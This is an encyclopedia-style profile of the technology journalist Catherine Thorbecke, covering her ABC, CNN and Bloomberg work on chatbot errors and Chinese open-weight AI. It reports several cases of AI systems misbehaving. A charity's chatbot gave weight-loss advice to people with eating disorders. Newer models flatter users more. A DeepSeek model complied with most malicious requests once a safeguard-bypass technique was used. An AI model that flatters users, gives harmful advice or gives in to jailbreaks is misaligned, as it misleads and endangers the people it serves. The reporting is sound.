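# Catherine Thorbecke's career in technology journalism, from ABC News to Bloomberg Opinion

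## Career in outline and the years at ABC News

Catherine Thorbecke is an American journalist who covers technology and business. Since 2024 she has written columns on Asian technology for Bloomberg Opinion, the commentary section of the financial news company Bloomberg. Before that she reported for CNN Business, and earlier still for ABC News, the news division of the American television network. In outline:

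- ABC News, from January 2016 or earlier until February 2022 or later: general news at first, business and technology by the end.
- CNN Business, after ABC and until mid-2024: news reports on technology, among them reports on AI chatbots and their errors.
- Bloomberg Opinion, from mid-2024: columns on Asian technology.

The most complete public account of Thorbecke's career is a few paragraphs in Roush (2024), *Bloomberg Opinion hires Thorbecke to cover Asia tech*, which announced her appointment on 11 June 2024 on Talking Biz News, a site about business journalism. According to Roush, Thorbecke graduated from New York University and would move from New York to Tokyo for the job. She had spent "more than six years" at ABC in various roles, finally leading the network's digital coverage of business and technology. She had also worked on "Good Morning America", ABC's flagship morning show,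 and was on the team that won the Daytime Emmy for Outstanding Morning Program in 2016 and 2017. The award honours a programme, so it is better evidence of where she worked than of how her own work was regarded. Roush also mentioned that she belonged to the Asian American Journalists Association and had covered issues affecting Asian Americans.

Hiring notices tend to repeat what the employer and the recruit supply, but bylines give a rough check on this one. Her earliest known ABC byline, listed on ABC News' *Catherine Thorbecke* author page, is dated 27 January 2016. The latest, on ABC News' *Catherine Thorbecke News Stories and Articles*, is dated 27 February 2022, six years and a month later. She may have joined before the first and left some time after the last. If "more than six years" means fewer than seven, she worked there for at most about eleven months outside that period. Both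 author pages show 2,028 results under her byline, more than one for every working day in the period, although the count includes shared bylines and may include duplicates.

Much of her later work concerns generative AI, software that produces new text, images or other material on request. The kind that handles text is called a large language model, which developers train on very large amounts of writing so that it produces likely continuations of a user's words. This is the technology behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, nine months after Thorbecke's last known ABC byline. Large language models are older than ChatGPT, and Kahn (2020), in *Google's ouster of a top A.I. researcher may have come down to this*, had already explained to business readers that developers made them by "sifting through huge libraries of text" and used them in search engines and digital assistants.

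### News reports, columns and reprints

Thorbecke reported news for ABC and CNN, and she writes opinion for Bloomberg. A column is a signed article that argues for the writer's own view, while a news report sets out facts and other people's statements without doing so. Newspapers often explain this difference to their readers. *Consumers could feel chip crunch for years* (2021), an unsigned editorial in *The Columbian*, a daily in Washington state, ran under a notice that "opinions represent the viewpoint of the author" and that the paper's editorial board works independently of its news department. The editorial gave the board's view, whereas the predictions in Thorbecke's ABC report on the same chip shortage five months later came from the two professors she interviewed.

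Only her columns are direct evidence of what she thinks. Her news reports carry some traces of her own voice. She wrote in one that inflation was pushing prices up "at an alarming pace", and in another she called a figure skater's performance "heartthrob-inducing". The choice of subjects and interviewees could also reflect her judgment, but at a large network an editor may well have made those choices. The ABC articles are good evidence of the subjects she regularly covered, but rather poor evidence of her opinions on them.

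Other outlets also reprint much of her work under licence, sometimes with a new headline and a later date. A local radio station's site carries one of her inflation reports as ABC Audio's *Consumer prices jump 7.5% over last 12 months, marking fastest pace* (2022), and Style Magazine's *Catherine Thorbecke, CNN* page collects CNN stories she wrote about events as late as spring 2024. Reprints of her Bloomberg columns usually keep her name and employer, as on the *Catherine Thorbecke, Bloomberg Opinion* page of NDTV in India and the *Catherine Thorbecke* page of Asharq Al-Awsat, a pan-Arab newspaper. The Singapore broadcaster CNA also adds "Commentary" before the headline. Its reprint of Thorbecke (2026), *AI armageddon looks different from China*, dated 16 September 2026, shows that she still held the Bloomberg post more than two years after the announcement.

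### From viral videos to the business desk

Thorbecke's first known ABC article, *Texas Road Rage Incident Caught on Camera* (Thorbecke, 2016), is a slight piece about a phone video of two drivers fighting with a baseball bat and some sort of pole at an intersection in Austin. The video had over 18 million views on YouTube. Her only source was William Costello, a police officer who told a press conference that the police were still trying to identify the men and that anyone who saw such a fight should call 911 instead of filming it.

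Most of the other 2016 headlines on ABC News' author page are of this sort. A Florida woman live-streamed her own alleged drunken driving; a chihuahua was returned to its owner after eight years; a suspect used his wanted poster as his Facebook profile picture. Social media appears often, mostly as the source of the story. Good Morning America's *All the Strange Places Pokemon Go Gyms Can Be Found*, dated 12 July 2016 and filed by ABC under Technology, is a partial exception. It lists odd spots, including the White House and the Pentagon, where players of a new phone game had found its virtual battlegrounds. The only serious part is the end, where Andy Hollinger of the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum told ABC that playing the game at the museum was "extremely inappropriate" and that the museum was trying to have itself removed from the game.

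Thorbecke also did fuller reporting that year. *Tensions Mount as Native American Tribe Fights to Block Oil Pipeline* (Thorbecke, 2016) covered the protests against the Dakota Access pipeline, a 1,172-mile oil line routed near the Standing Rock Sioux reservation in North Dakota. Protesters and private security guards had clashed the previous Saturday, and she reported both sides' accounts without clearly favoring either. Tribal officials counted 30 people hit with pepper spray and 12 bitten by dogs, while the sheriff's office counted three injured workers. Dallas Goldtooth, who said he had been there, told her that the company had bulldozed a sacred site and that the protesters had walked up with their hands raised. Donnell Preskey, a spokesperson for the sheriff, said that 300 protesters, some carrying sticks or flagpoles, had trespassed and faced only 14 guards. Thorbecke also quoted the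 tribe's chairman, David Archambault II, and a Justice Department spokesperson, and noted that the pipeline company had not replied.

Dated headlines show that Thorbecke moved to business and technology sometime between about October 2018 and autumn 2020. At the start of that period, her Good Morning America author page listed lifestyle and human-interest features, such as stories on a couple who had retired in their early forties, the radio host Delilah on her son's suicide, and Prince Harry and Meghan Markle with koalas. By autumn 2020 the page was full of stories on false news outlets on Facebook, Twitter's measures against election misinformation and 5G mobile networks. That November she covered a Senate hearing where lawmakers questioned Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook and Jack Dorsey of Twitter. In May 2021 nearly every headline was about business or technology, with several on the ransomware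 attack that shut down Colonial Pipeline, a major fuel supplier, and others on bitcoin, SpaceX and Apple's new privacy settings.

Thorbecke continued to report some general news. Her October 2021 articles covered the Facebook outage and the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen, but also lead in the tap water of Benton Harbor, Michigan, and a mid-match protest by women footballers. In January and February 2022, her last known weeks of ABC bylines, she wrote about Spotify's trouble over the podcaster Joe Rogan, a union drive at an Amazon warehouse in Alabama, and the Australian Open's decision to let spectators wear T-shirts supporting the Chinese tennis player Peng Shuai.

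### Six articles from 2021 and 2022

Thorbecke's business beat included the monthly inflation figures. On 10 February 2022, she reported that the Labor Department's consumer price index, which tracks what Americans pay for a fixed basket of goods and services, had risen 7.5% in a year, the largest annual increase since February 1982 (*Consumer prices jump 7.5% over last 12 months, marking fastest pace*, 2022). Food had gone up 7% and energy 27%. Petrol fell by 0.8% in January but still cost 40% more than a year earlier. The only person she quoted was President Joe Biden, who conceded "real stress at the kitchen table" in a written statement and pointed to forecasts that inflation would ease by the end of the year. She had written much the same article in May 2021, when the annual rise was 4.2%, and in January 2022, when it was 7% (*Consumer prices climb 7% in the past year, highest jump since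 1982*, 2022).

Company news could depend just as much on official statements. In *Peloton, once a pandemic darling, to cut 2,800 jobs* (2022), Thorbecke reported that the exercise bike maker would lay off about 20% of its corporate staff and replace its chief executive, John Foley, with Barry McCarthy, formerly of Spotify and Netflix. She quoted only Foley and McCarthy, using upbeat remarks from the company's announcement. She supplied the bad news herself, reporting that reopened gyms had cut demand, the shares had lost some 75% from their peak, and the latest quarterly loss was about $439 million. The article includes no analysts or employees losing their jobs, as is often the case in same-day stories like this one.

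Her technology coverage also included politics and law. Thorbecke (2021), in *Google defends work visas for 90,000 immigrants, majority of whom are women*, described a brief that Google and more than two dozen other companies had filed in a Washington court about the H-4 programme, which lets the spouses of skilled foreign workers on H-1B visas take jobs in the United States. She quoted the brief and, at length, a blog post by Catherine Lacavera, a Google vice president for legal affairs, who argued that ending the programme would hurt families and the economy and would affect mostly women. She gave one sentence to the American workers who had sued in 2015, arguing that they had lost their jobs to foreigners on visas. This imbalance is weak evidence of her own views on immigration, because the filing was the day's news and a reporter writing it up that afternoon would have had Google's words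 in front of her and the plaintiffs' case only as background.

*Amid renewed fears and familiar aches, Asian Americans celebrate Olympic wins* (Thorbecke, 2022) confirms Roush's remark about Asian American issues. It covers the gold medals of the snowboarder Chloe Kim and the figure skater Nathan Chen at the Beijing Winter Games alongside the killing of Christina Yuna Lee, whom an attacker stabbed more than 40 times in her New York apartment that same week. Thorbecke interviewed Chen, the activist Amanda Nguyen and Michelle Hanabusa, a former competitive skater who co-founded the nonprofit Hate Is A Virus. Nguyen spoke of the "perpetual foreigner stereotype", the assumption that Asian Americans remain foreign however many generations their families have lived in the country. The article supports this with examples from figure skating's past, such as an advertiser's 1992 remark that Kristi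 Yamaguchi's endorsements were suffering because of "her Japanese face and her Japanese name". ABC filed the piece under Sports, but most of it is about race and belonging. It is the most personal in tone of the six and the closest to advocacy, though the appeals for Asian American history in schools and for attention to the violence are Nguyen's and Hanabusa's.

The last ABC article known to carry Thorbecke's name, written with Samara Lynn, is *Meet entrepreneurs of color building Tulsa's former Black Wall Street*, which profiles the founders of nine young companies in Tulsa, Oklahoma. In 1921 a white mob had destroyed Greenwood, the city's prosperous Black district, killing about 300 people and burning 35 acres. The businesses include Bootup, whose chief executive Chandler Malone said it had placed over 320 people in their first technology jobs, a same-day laundry service and a maker of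 sports bras. Several founders had come for a local programme that supports startups, and they praised its money, contacts and advice. The article includes no outside assessment of the programme and does not address how many of the companies were making money. It gives a detailed and often moving account of why the founders chose Tulsa, but little evidence on whether the city was becoming a technology centre. A reprint on an Atlanta radio station's site credits only ABC News, but ABC's own author page names both writers.

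Thorbecke's ABC article closest to her later work for Bloomberg is *Why the global chip shortage threatens the economy, national security and Americans' 'status quo'*, a Good Morning America explainer of 26 January 2022. It began with a Commerce Department survey showing that the typical buyer of chips, such as a carmaker, held enough for 40 days in 2019 but for less than five in 2021. A few weeks' stoppage at a plant abroad could therefore close a factory in the United States. Thorbecke reported that about 87% of the world's chip factory capacity was in Asia, and about 63% in Taiwan alone, which made tension between Taiwan and China a problem for American industry.

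She then explained each cause with the help of Awi Federgruen of Columbia Business School and Morris Cohen of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. The pandemic had closed chip plants in Asia just as people working from home were buying more computers. Carmakers had worsened their own shortage by cutting chip orders early on, when they expected demand for cars to collapse. When demand returned, chip manufacturers had no spare capacity. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, wanted Congress to approve $52 billion for the chip industry, and Intel had just announced more than $20 billion for two factories in Ohio. Cohen welcomed the new plants but told ABC that they would take years to build and that until then American companies would have to keep buying from the same places because "we don't have an alternative."

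## Reporting on chatbots and their errors at CNN Business

Thorbecke was writing for CNN Business by January 2023. She worked from New York, and Roush described her beat as "the wide-ranging impacts of technology and innovation on our society and culture". Her subjects in 2024 varied widely and included job cuts at Snap, a nationwide outage at the phone company AT&T, who would pay after a cargo ship hit a bridge in Baltimore, and a man with the nerve disease ALS who used a brain implant to alert his caregiver.

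Many of these stories were ordinary company news with some social interest. In March 2024 she covered Airbnb's worldwide ban on indoor security cameras, which followed years of reports of hidden ones. The ban probably changed little for most hosts, since most of the company's more than seven million listings reported no such cameras, according to Mohtasham's *Airbnb bans all indoor security cameras* (2024). The following month Thorbecke reported that Google had dismissed 50 workers after protests against its cloud computing contract with the Israeli government. The number came from the protest organisers, and the headline attributed it to them. Axios' *Google fires more employees over protest of cloud contract with Israel* (2024) gave about the same total and put the contract at $1.2 billion.

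Her reporting on AI was more sustained. Throughout 2023 she returned to chatbots and writing tools that produced false or harmful statements.

### CNET's corrections and Bard's telescope error

In January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT's release, Thorbecke reported in *Plagued with errors* that the technology news site CNET had corrected a number of articles written with an AI tool. Connie Guglielmo, the editor-in-chief, had disclosed in an editorial that the tool, which CNET built, had helped write 77 stories since November, about 1% of what the site published. Editors had prepared the outlines and revised the drafts. After another site, Futurism, revealed the practice and found errors in one story, CNET audited the rest and found more to correct. It also replaced some phrases that "were not entirely original" and paused its use of the tool.

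The worst known error was in an explainer on compound interest, which suggested that a saver who deposited $10,000 at 3% interest, compounded annually, would earn $10,300 in a year. The saver would earn $300. The explainer had included the deposit in the earnings, overstating them by a factor of about 34. An editor evidently missed the error, which would have been easy to do because $10,300 is the correct balance at the end of the year.

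CNET did not immediately respond to CNN, and the article relies largely on Guglielmo's editorial. But Thorbecke pointed out that Guglielmo had not said how many of the 77 stories needed correcting, or how many of the corrections were substantial. Without those numbers, readers could not work out how often the tool failed or compare it with CNET's human writers.

The next failure was much more public. Google had posted a demonstration of Bard, its unreleased competitor to ChatGPT, in which a user asked which discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope would interest a nine-year-old. Thorbecke reported in *Google shares lose $100 billion after company's AI chatbot makes an error*, in February 2023, that one of Bard's answers was that the telescope had taken the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. NASA credits the first such image to the European Southern Observatory's Very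 Large Telescope, in 2004. Reuters first reported the mistake, and shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell 7.7% that Wednesday, wiping $100 billion off a market value that must have been around $1.3 trillion.

Investors had other news to consider besides the mistake, though the headline implies that it caused the whole fall. Microsoft had announced a version of its Bing search engine with ChatGPT's technology the day before, and Google held an event in Paris about AI in search that Wednesday. Thorbecke mentioned both but did not ask whether they had also moved the shares. A factual error about a telescope could hardly be worth $100 billion in itself, though it may have mattered as a sign that Google was rushing. Thorbecke similarly wrote that Google, in trying to keep pace, was risking its search engine's reputation for reliable information. She did not attribute that judgment to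 anyone, and it is more openly analytical than most of what she wrote for ABC. Google's spokesperson told CNN that the error showed "the importance of a rigorous testing process", which the company was just starting.

### Harmful advice from a charity's chatbot

The CNET and Bard errors mainly embarrassed the companies. *National Eating Disorders Association takes its AI chatbot offline after complaints*, also from 2023, covers a potentially dangerous case. The association, an American charity, had withdrawn its chatbot Tessa because it might have given users "harmful" information. The charity gave no examples, so Thorbecke cited social media posts indicating that Tessa had advised a user with an eating disorder to count calories and try to lose weight.

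The charity had reportedly dismissed its telephone helpline staff after they voted to unionise. In a recording obtained by the public broadcaster NPR, an executive spoke of a "transition to Tessa", though Thorbecke wrote that CNN had not confirmed the recording. She quoted the helpline workers' union, which expected "irreparable harm to the eating disorders community", and the charity's chief executive, Liz Thompson, who denied that the chatbot was meant to replace anyone.

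Thompson blamed the bad advice on "bad actors" who had tried to trick the chatbot, and said that only a small fraction of users had received it. The article includes no independent assessment of this explanation, which soon looked doubtful. In June, Michigan Public (2023), a public radio station, reported that researchers had designed Tessa to help prevent eating disorders, and that AI capabilities added later had caused the weight-loss advice.

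### Why language models make things up

In August 2023, Thorbecke wrote about hallucination in general, the usual term for a false statement that an AI model presents as fact, in *AI tools make things up a lot, and that's a huge problem*. She cited the earlier errors by Bard about a telescope and by CNET about compound interest, and added the case of a New York lawyer who had used ChatGPT for research and submitted a brief with six "bogus" court cases.

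The August explainer and the reports on CNET and Bard all rely on specific failures and give the companies' responses. Independent academics appear only in the explainer. For the CNET report, Thorbecke relied on the editor's account, and in the Bard report she referred to unnamed "experts" who had long warned about inaccurate information.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University and a co-author of the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, explained to her that developers train a large language model to "produce a plausible sounding answer". A false answer can meet that standard as well as a true one. "There is no knowledge of truth there," he said. He disliked both "hallucinating" and "lying" as descriptions, since they imply that something has gone wrong or that the model means harm. He preferred to compare the models to his son at age four, who would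 keep adding to a story for as long as someone asked what happened next.

Venkatasubramanian also called the models fragile. A very small change in the input can change the output dramatically, so the models can fail in too many ways for developers to find them all. He concluded that people should not yet use such tools where the results would materially affect anyone, and cited screening job applicants as an example of potential harm.

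Jevin West of the University of Washington told Thorbecke that chatbots make things up "with pure confidence", the same confidence with which they name the capital of the United States, so users who do not already know the answer have trouble spotting a false one. He also doubted that anyone could eliminate hallucinations, because researchers could not trace their causes and hallucinations might be "an intrinsic characteristic of these things that will always be there".

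Later research supports and extends Venkatasubramanian's account. According to the review of earlier work in *PhantomBench* (2026), training encourages models to answer even when they are uncertain, and they invent most about subjects that are rare in their training data. This helps explain why a model can be right about capital cities and wrong about obscure court cases. It also gives some reason to be more optimistic than West sounded, because if training rewards guessing, developers can reduce false answers by rewarding "I don't know" instead, even if the model learns no new facts.

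### Sam Altman's forecast and current models

The most testable statement in the explainer came from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who predicted in Delhi in June 2023 that it would take a year and a half or two years to get hallucinations to "a much, much better place". He added that there was a balance between creativity and accuracy, and joked that he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers "the least of anybody on Earth". His forecast was for between December 2024 and June 2025, but he did not say how to measure the improvement.

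*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced one possible measure, a test by the company Artificial Analysis, five months after Altman's later date. The test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics and is scored from -100 to 100. Correct answers raise the score, false ones lower it, and declining to answer carries no penalty. A model with as many false answers as correct ones scores zero. Only four of the first 40 models scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, and the best, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13. The questions are deliberately hard, but on this evidence the problem was not in "a much, much better place" by the time Altman had given.

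The best results then improved quickly. In April 2026, the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' results page was 17%, for a version of xAI's Grok. By November, a new Google model had scored 4.2% on an updated version of the test, according to Voss (2026) in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*.

arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) explained that these percentages cover only the questions a model could not answer correctly, and give the share of them on which it produced a false answer instead of admitting ignorance. Gemini 4 Carbon answered at least 45% of the questions correctly, which leaves at most 55%. Its 4.2% rate therefore means that it gave false answers to at most about 2.3% of all the questions, or roughly one in 43.

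Other models did far worse. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest share of correct answers on the list in April, 57%, but its hallucination rate was 86%, so it answered more than a third of all the questions falsely and gave users little indication of which answers to believe.

Progress also depends on the kind of error. In the Russian-language article *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, Gubailovsky (2026) reported that Stanford researchers had tested twenty models with prompts that exposed 50 well-known quirks in earlier ones. The newest models hardly ever invented references, but they had become more inclined to flatter their users. Improvement is harder to see in software. Models asked to write code sometimes include packages, or ready-made pieces of software, that do not exist. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) put the share of invented package names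 at 3.6% to 5.0% for five recent models, none of which did better than the best model of 2024.

Chatbots have a better record on everyday questions. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes many of the answers as reliable, but reports that some presented outdated information as current, or rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied to all of it.

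The mistake made by the lawyer in Thorbecke's explainer has since become common. According to Voss, a public tracker listed 1,598 American court cases with AI-fabricated citations by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) mentions such filings by prominent law firms as recently as April. This is consistent with the Stanford finding, because the tracker counts cases, not the share of AI answers that are false. Many more lawyers also use AI now, some presumably with older or weaker models.

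Altman was right about the direction but too optimistic about the date, by perhaps a year for the best models and by more for many others. West has not been proved wrong, since even the best models still make things up, but the rate has fallen much further than his remarks suggested it could.

### A lawsuit and an anniversary

Thorbecke covered legal action against AI companies as well as chatbot errors. In June 2023, *OpenAI, maker of ChatGPT, hit with proposed class action lawsuit* (Thorbecke, 2023) reported on a complaint of nearly 160 pages that accused OpenAI of taking "massive amounts of personal data from the internet" to train its models. The plaintiffs wanted a temporary freeze on further commercial use of its products and "data dividends" for the people whose information it had used. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft, the other defendant she named, responded immediately, so the article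 gave only the views of the plaintiffs and their law firm.

Thorbecke took a broader view that November in *A year after ChatGPT's release, the AI revolution is just beginning*. She cited one study in which ChatGPT had already reduced work and earnings for freelance copywriters and designers, and another in which it improved consultants' performance by about 40%. She also quoted Venkatasubramanian again, who called some of the industry's claims about solving major world problems "nonsense".

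Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia and a former research manager at OpenAI, thought that people paid too much attention to what AI could currently do and too little to how fast it was improving. The best hallucination rates later fell, which is one example in his favour. He expected AI to take over many jobs and suggested taxing AI companies to share out the gains. Thorbecke did not choose between the two men, but she wrote in her own voice that the road to a "techno-utopia" was often bumpy. This was a mild form of the scepticism towards AI companies that she later argued openly as a columnist.

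## Columns on Asian technology companies and China's AI industry

According to Roush, Thorbecke was to work for Bloomberg from Tokyo, but it is unclear whether she still lives there. In February 2025 she said she covered technology from Asia, and that July she wrote from Shanghai. More recent author notes, such as the one under her April 2026 column in the Taipei Times, list her beat and earlier employers but no city.

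The Japan Times reprinted 20 of her columns between August 2024 and September 2025. In one, she urged Japan to be bolder about start-ups, since it had only 10 private ones worth at least $1 billion, against 714 in the United States. She later worried that just 9% of Japanese consumers said they had used generative AI. She was sceptical of a plan by Masayoshi Son, the founder of the investment company SoftBank, for a $1 trillion AI and robotics hub in Arizona. She expected Asian companies to lead in AI robots. She thought Taiwan's TSMC, the world's largest chipmaker, would withstand both US tariffs and attempts to steal its trade secrets. She doubted that Elon Musk would rescue TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, from a US ban. She wanted Malaysia's social media rules to focus on the harms of online abuse, and argued that banning Australian teenagers from YouTube would not keep them safe.

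About half of these columns concern China or Chinese companies. Her most sustained argument is about China's AI industry, and it began with DeepSeek.

### DeepSeek and the American response

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of a hedge fund, had existed since 2023, but few American investors paid attention to it until it released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a model that reasons through a problem in steps before answering. By the end of the month, US technology shares had lost billions of dollars in value because of the news.

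In a column that Advisor Perspectives (2025) reprinted on 31 January, Thorbecke asked why Silicon Valley was so surprised. She blamed American exceptionalism and "the xenophobia that underpins it", but also gave more ordinary reasons: few foreign reporters remained in China, Chinese people used a different language and different social networks, and Chinese founders such as DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng had learned to keep quiet after a government crackdown on the industry. The ordinary reasons alone would probably explain why a small company went unnoticed.

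Thorbecke's evidence for prejudice was mainly that some people in the West had dismissed DeepSeek as a copycat after Microsoft said it was looking into whether the company had trained its models on the output of OpenAI's models without permission. She found this ironic, because OpenAI had trained its own models on writing and art scraped from the internet. The irony does not settle whether DeepSeek used OpenAI's output, which matters for judging how much of the breakthrough was its own.

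She also thought that US controls on exports of advanced chips to China had backfired to some extent, because they had forced DeepSeek's engineers "to do more with less" and encouraged Beijing to invest in domestic chipmaking. Jack Corrigan of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology made a similar argument to GZERO Media. This is a plausible explanation of DeepSeek's efficiency, but a weaker case against the controls, since nobody knows what the same engineers would have built with all the chips they wanted.

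A few days later, in a column that the Indian newspaper Deccan Herald reprinted, Thorbecke predicted that DeepSeek would soon face "a sweeping US crackdown". The company stored user data on Chinese servers, and Washington was already trying to ban TikTok on similar grounds. But she argued that a ban could remove only the app. DeepSeek had published its models' weights, the numerical values that a model learns in training, so anyone could download a model, modify it and run it on their own machines without sending data to China. Thorbecke usually calls such models "open source", though she acknowledged that "open-weight" is more precise because DeepSeek had withheld some details of its training data. She advised American companies and policymakers to learn from DeepSeek's work and embrace open models themselves.

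The crackdown has so far been narrower than she expected. NASA, the Navy and Congress banned DeepSeek's models from their devices early on. In October 2026, *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) described an order from the Department of Homeland Security that restricts the company and its models in federal civilian procurement but does not restrict private use. Her argument about the limits of a ban has held up better. Brand and Lambert could not tell how the order would apply to models that other developers had adapted from DeepSeek's or trained on their output.

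### Price wars and "involution"

In *China's AI Strategy Relies on Frenzy and Frenemies*, Thorbecke reported from the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Her best example of the pace of Chinese AI was the e-commerce giant Alibaba's response to a rival, the start-up Moonshot. Within about a week of Moonshot's release of Kimi K2, a large open model that was good at coding, Alibaba had updated its own model, Qwen, to improve at the same skills. She also repeated a boast in state media that China had released 1,500 large AI models, though that count does not measure their quality.

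At the conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed an international body to develop AI jointly and offered to share Chinese technology, especially with poorer countries. Days earlier, President Donald Trump had promised that America would win the AI race. Thorbecke judged China's plan "more strategic in the long run" but was unsure how many countries would side with Beijing. She added that Trump had just handed Chinese companies "a major gift" by letting Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, resume sales of its H20 chip in China. A year later, Xi Jinping himself gave the conference's keynote speech, according to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*.

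Two other columns that year discussed the downside of the crowd of competitors in Shanghai. In June, *China's AI Dragons Risk Choking Each Other* (Thorbecke, 2025) compared AI to China's food delivery wars, which had pushed the price of a bubble tea as low as 1.68 yuan, about 30 Singapore cents. Thorbecke returned to the subject with an interview in *China's AI Dragons Must Survive 'Involution' to Conquer the World*, which CSET (2025) dates to 14 October. "Involution" translates *neijuan*, young people's slang for working ever harder for ever smaller rewards.

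Thorbecke interviewed Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu, a Beijing start-up that came out of Tsinghua University and now calls itself Z.ai abroad. Zhang said open models stopped a few gatekeepers from monopolising the technology, but conceded that they were "not enough to sustain a company". Few Chinese consumers would pay for AI, and so many companies gave their models away that it was hard to charge for one. Zhang rejected the foreign assumption that government subsidies explained everything, and expected prices to return to a reasonable level as the industry matured.

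Thorbecke thought a painful shakeout was inevitable, though perhaps far off. She also argued that competition had done more than industrial policy to drive Chinese AI. Her evidence included a ranking by OpenCompass, which tests models on reasoning, knowledge, mathematics and coding. In October 2025, American companies still held the top places, but only four of them made the top 20, compared with ten Chinese companies. The ranking shows how many Chinese companies were competitive, but not what made them so. The central government had just published a plan to put AI into almost every industry, while Xi was asking whether every province needed to develop the same technologies.

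Prices have not recovered as Zhang hoped. DeepSeek has since made a 75% discount on its main model permanent, which Semafor described as an escalation of the price war, and the model now costs less than a tenth as much as OpenAI's. In a February 2026 column on Chinese video generators, which NDTV carried, Thorbecke argued that the real contest was shifting to products people would pay for.

The state has also become more directly involved. In April 2026 Chinese regulators ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese roots. War on the Rocks described the order as Beijing's first use of its foreign investment rules to reverse a completed acquisition, and as a signal to founders that free competition would eventually give way to government direction. Thorbecke may well be right that competition built the industry, but companies that succeed now have less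 freedom to decide what to do next.

### Why Chinese labs give models away

Thorbecke's fullest defence of open models is her April 2026 column in the Taipei Times, which she wrote because she feared that the practice of releasing them was ending. Alibaba had just released its third proprietary model, which outsiders could use but not download. She admitted in the column that she had spent the previous year "cheering" for open source.

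She began with the motives for releasing free models. A free model wins a small lab prestige and attention abroad. It also weakens the advantage American companies hope to gain from enormous spending on data centres, because customers are less likely to pay when a free alternative is nearly as good. Labs can learn from one another's weights, which speeds up the whole industry. Chinese programmers had long refused to pay for software anyway, and Beijing had come to approve of open models. But none of this covers the cost of training and running AI. Zhipu and another start-up, MiniMax, had gone public and now had shareholders to satisfy, while Alibaba was looking for ways to offset its costs.

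Developers worried about Alibaba in particular because so many of them depended on its Qwen models. According to Thorbecke, Qwen accounted for more than half of all downloads of open models worldwide, and researchers used it more than any other as a base for smaller, specialised models. Singapore's government also built on it. If Alibaba kept its best models closed, these users could keep the versions they had but would gradually fall behind.

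American start-ups also relied on Chinese models. The coding company Cursor, valued at $29.3 billion, had revealed in March that it built its Composer 2 model partly on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz estimated that about 80% of the companies that pitched to the firm and used open models were using Chinese ones. The estimate excludes companies that used only closed models, so it is not a share of all start-ups. Download counts are also an imperfect measure, since people can download a model and never use it.

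Some evidence supports Thorbecke's claim that developers were choosing Chinese models in large numbers. Four of the six most-used models in April 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, were Chinese, according to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. However, OpenRouter's customers are not typical of all AI users.

Thorbecke expected Chinese labs to mix open and closed releases rather than give up on openness, and called DeepSeek's next model "the next real test". DeepSeek passed that test by publishing the weights of V4 that same month. Willison (2026) noted in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)* that the company had also published the weights of updates in July and August. In August, *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs China* (Shao and Graylin, 2026) also counted Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 among China's leading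 open models.

Beijing's own policy is a new source of uncertainty. In October China's commerce ministry proposed requiring companies to get approval before sharing frontier models abroad. Brand and Lambert thought many people had overreacted, since the draft provides for automatic approval of open-source technology, but the same rules could later allow tighter control.

### Are open models too dangerous?

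The April column also addressed the fear that open models could help criminals or terrorists. The question had become more urgent that month because Mythos, a new model from the American company Anthropic, had caused alarm about cybersecurity. Thorbecke called some of the concern legitimate and some of it "reflexive". She wrote that anyone who wanted to turn an enormous model into a weapon would still need immense computing resources, and that openness lets more people look for flaws. She did not find it reassuring that the alternative was to trust large technology companies to know best.

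Anthropic argued the opposite in an essay the following month. According to a summary by gu-log (2026), the company was especially worried about models that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A developer can train a model to refuse such requests, but once the weights are public, anyone can remove that training, and the developer cannot take the model back. The essay also cited a US government test of a 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1. When testers used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, the model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

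The 94% figure is less relevant to open weights than it looks, because it reflects DeepSeek's poor refusal training, which would be a problem in a closed model too. Anthropic's more basic argument, about removing safeguards, would apply even to a well-trained model. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome, but this doesn't make the argument wrong.

Thorbecke's point about computing power is her weakest reply, because running a large model takes far less computing power than training one. The August version of V4 Pro is an 893-gigabyte download, which is too big for an ordinary laptop but not for rented servers, and smaller models need less. Her point about inspection is better, since outside researchers can study an open model without its developer's permission. But finding a flaw does not fix it in the copies people have already downloaded.

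Thorbecke is more persuasive about the power that companies and governments have over AI users. Anthropic at first secretly gave Fable 5 users a weaker model's answers when it suspected them of trying to copy Fable 5's abilities. The company apologised after researchers objected, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*. In June the US government stopped Anthropic from offering Mythos and Fable 5 to foreigners. Fortune (2026) expected this to help open models, because neither a company nor a government can cut off a model that users run themselves. In *Anthropic's retreat is a win for Chinese open-source AI*, Thorbecke (2026) argued that Chinese labs could now advertise their models as more reliable as well as cheaper.

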